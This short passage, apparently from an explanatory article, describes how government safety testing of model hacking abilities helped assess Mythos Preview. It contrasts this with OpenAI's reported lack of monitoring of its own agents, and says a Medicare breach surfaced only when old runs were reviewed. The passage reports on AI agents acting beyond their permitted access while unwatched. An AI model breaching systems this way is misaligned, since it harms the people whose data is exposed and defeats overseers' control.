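Safety research helped governments judge the danger from Mythos. The AI Security Institute had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems soon after the announcement. OpenAI had no comparable monitoring of its own agents. According to a New York Times report that Stone cites, employees had warned months before the July attacks that the company was not monitoring its tests adequately. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing billions of old runs.
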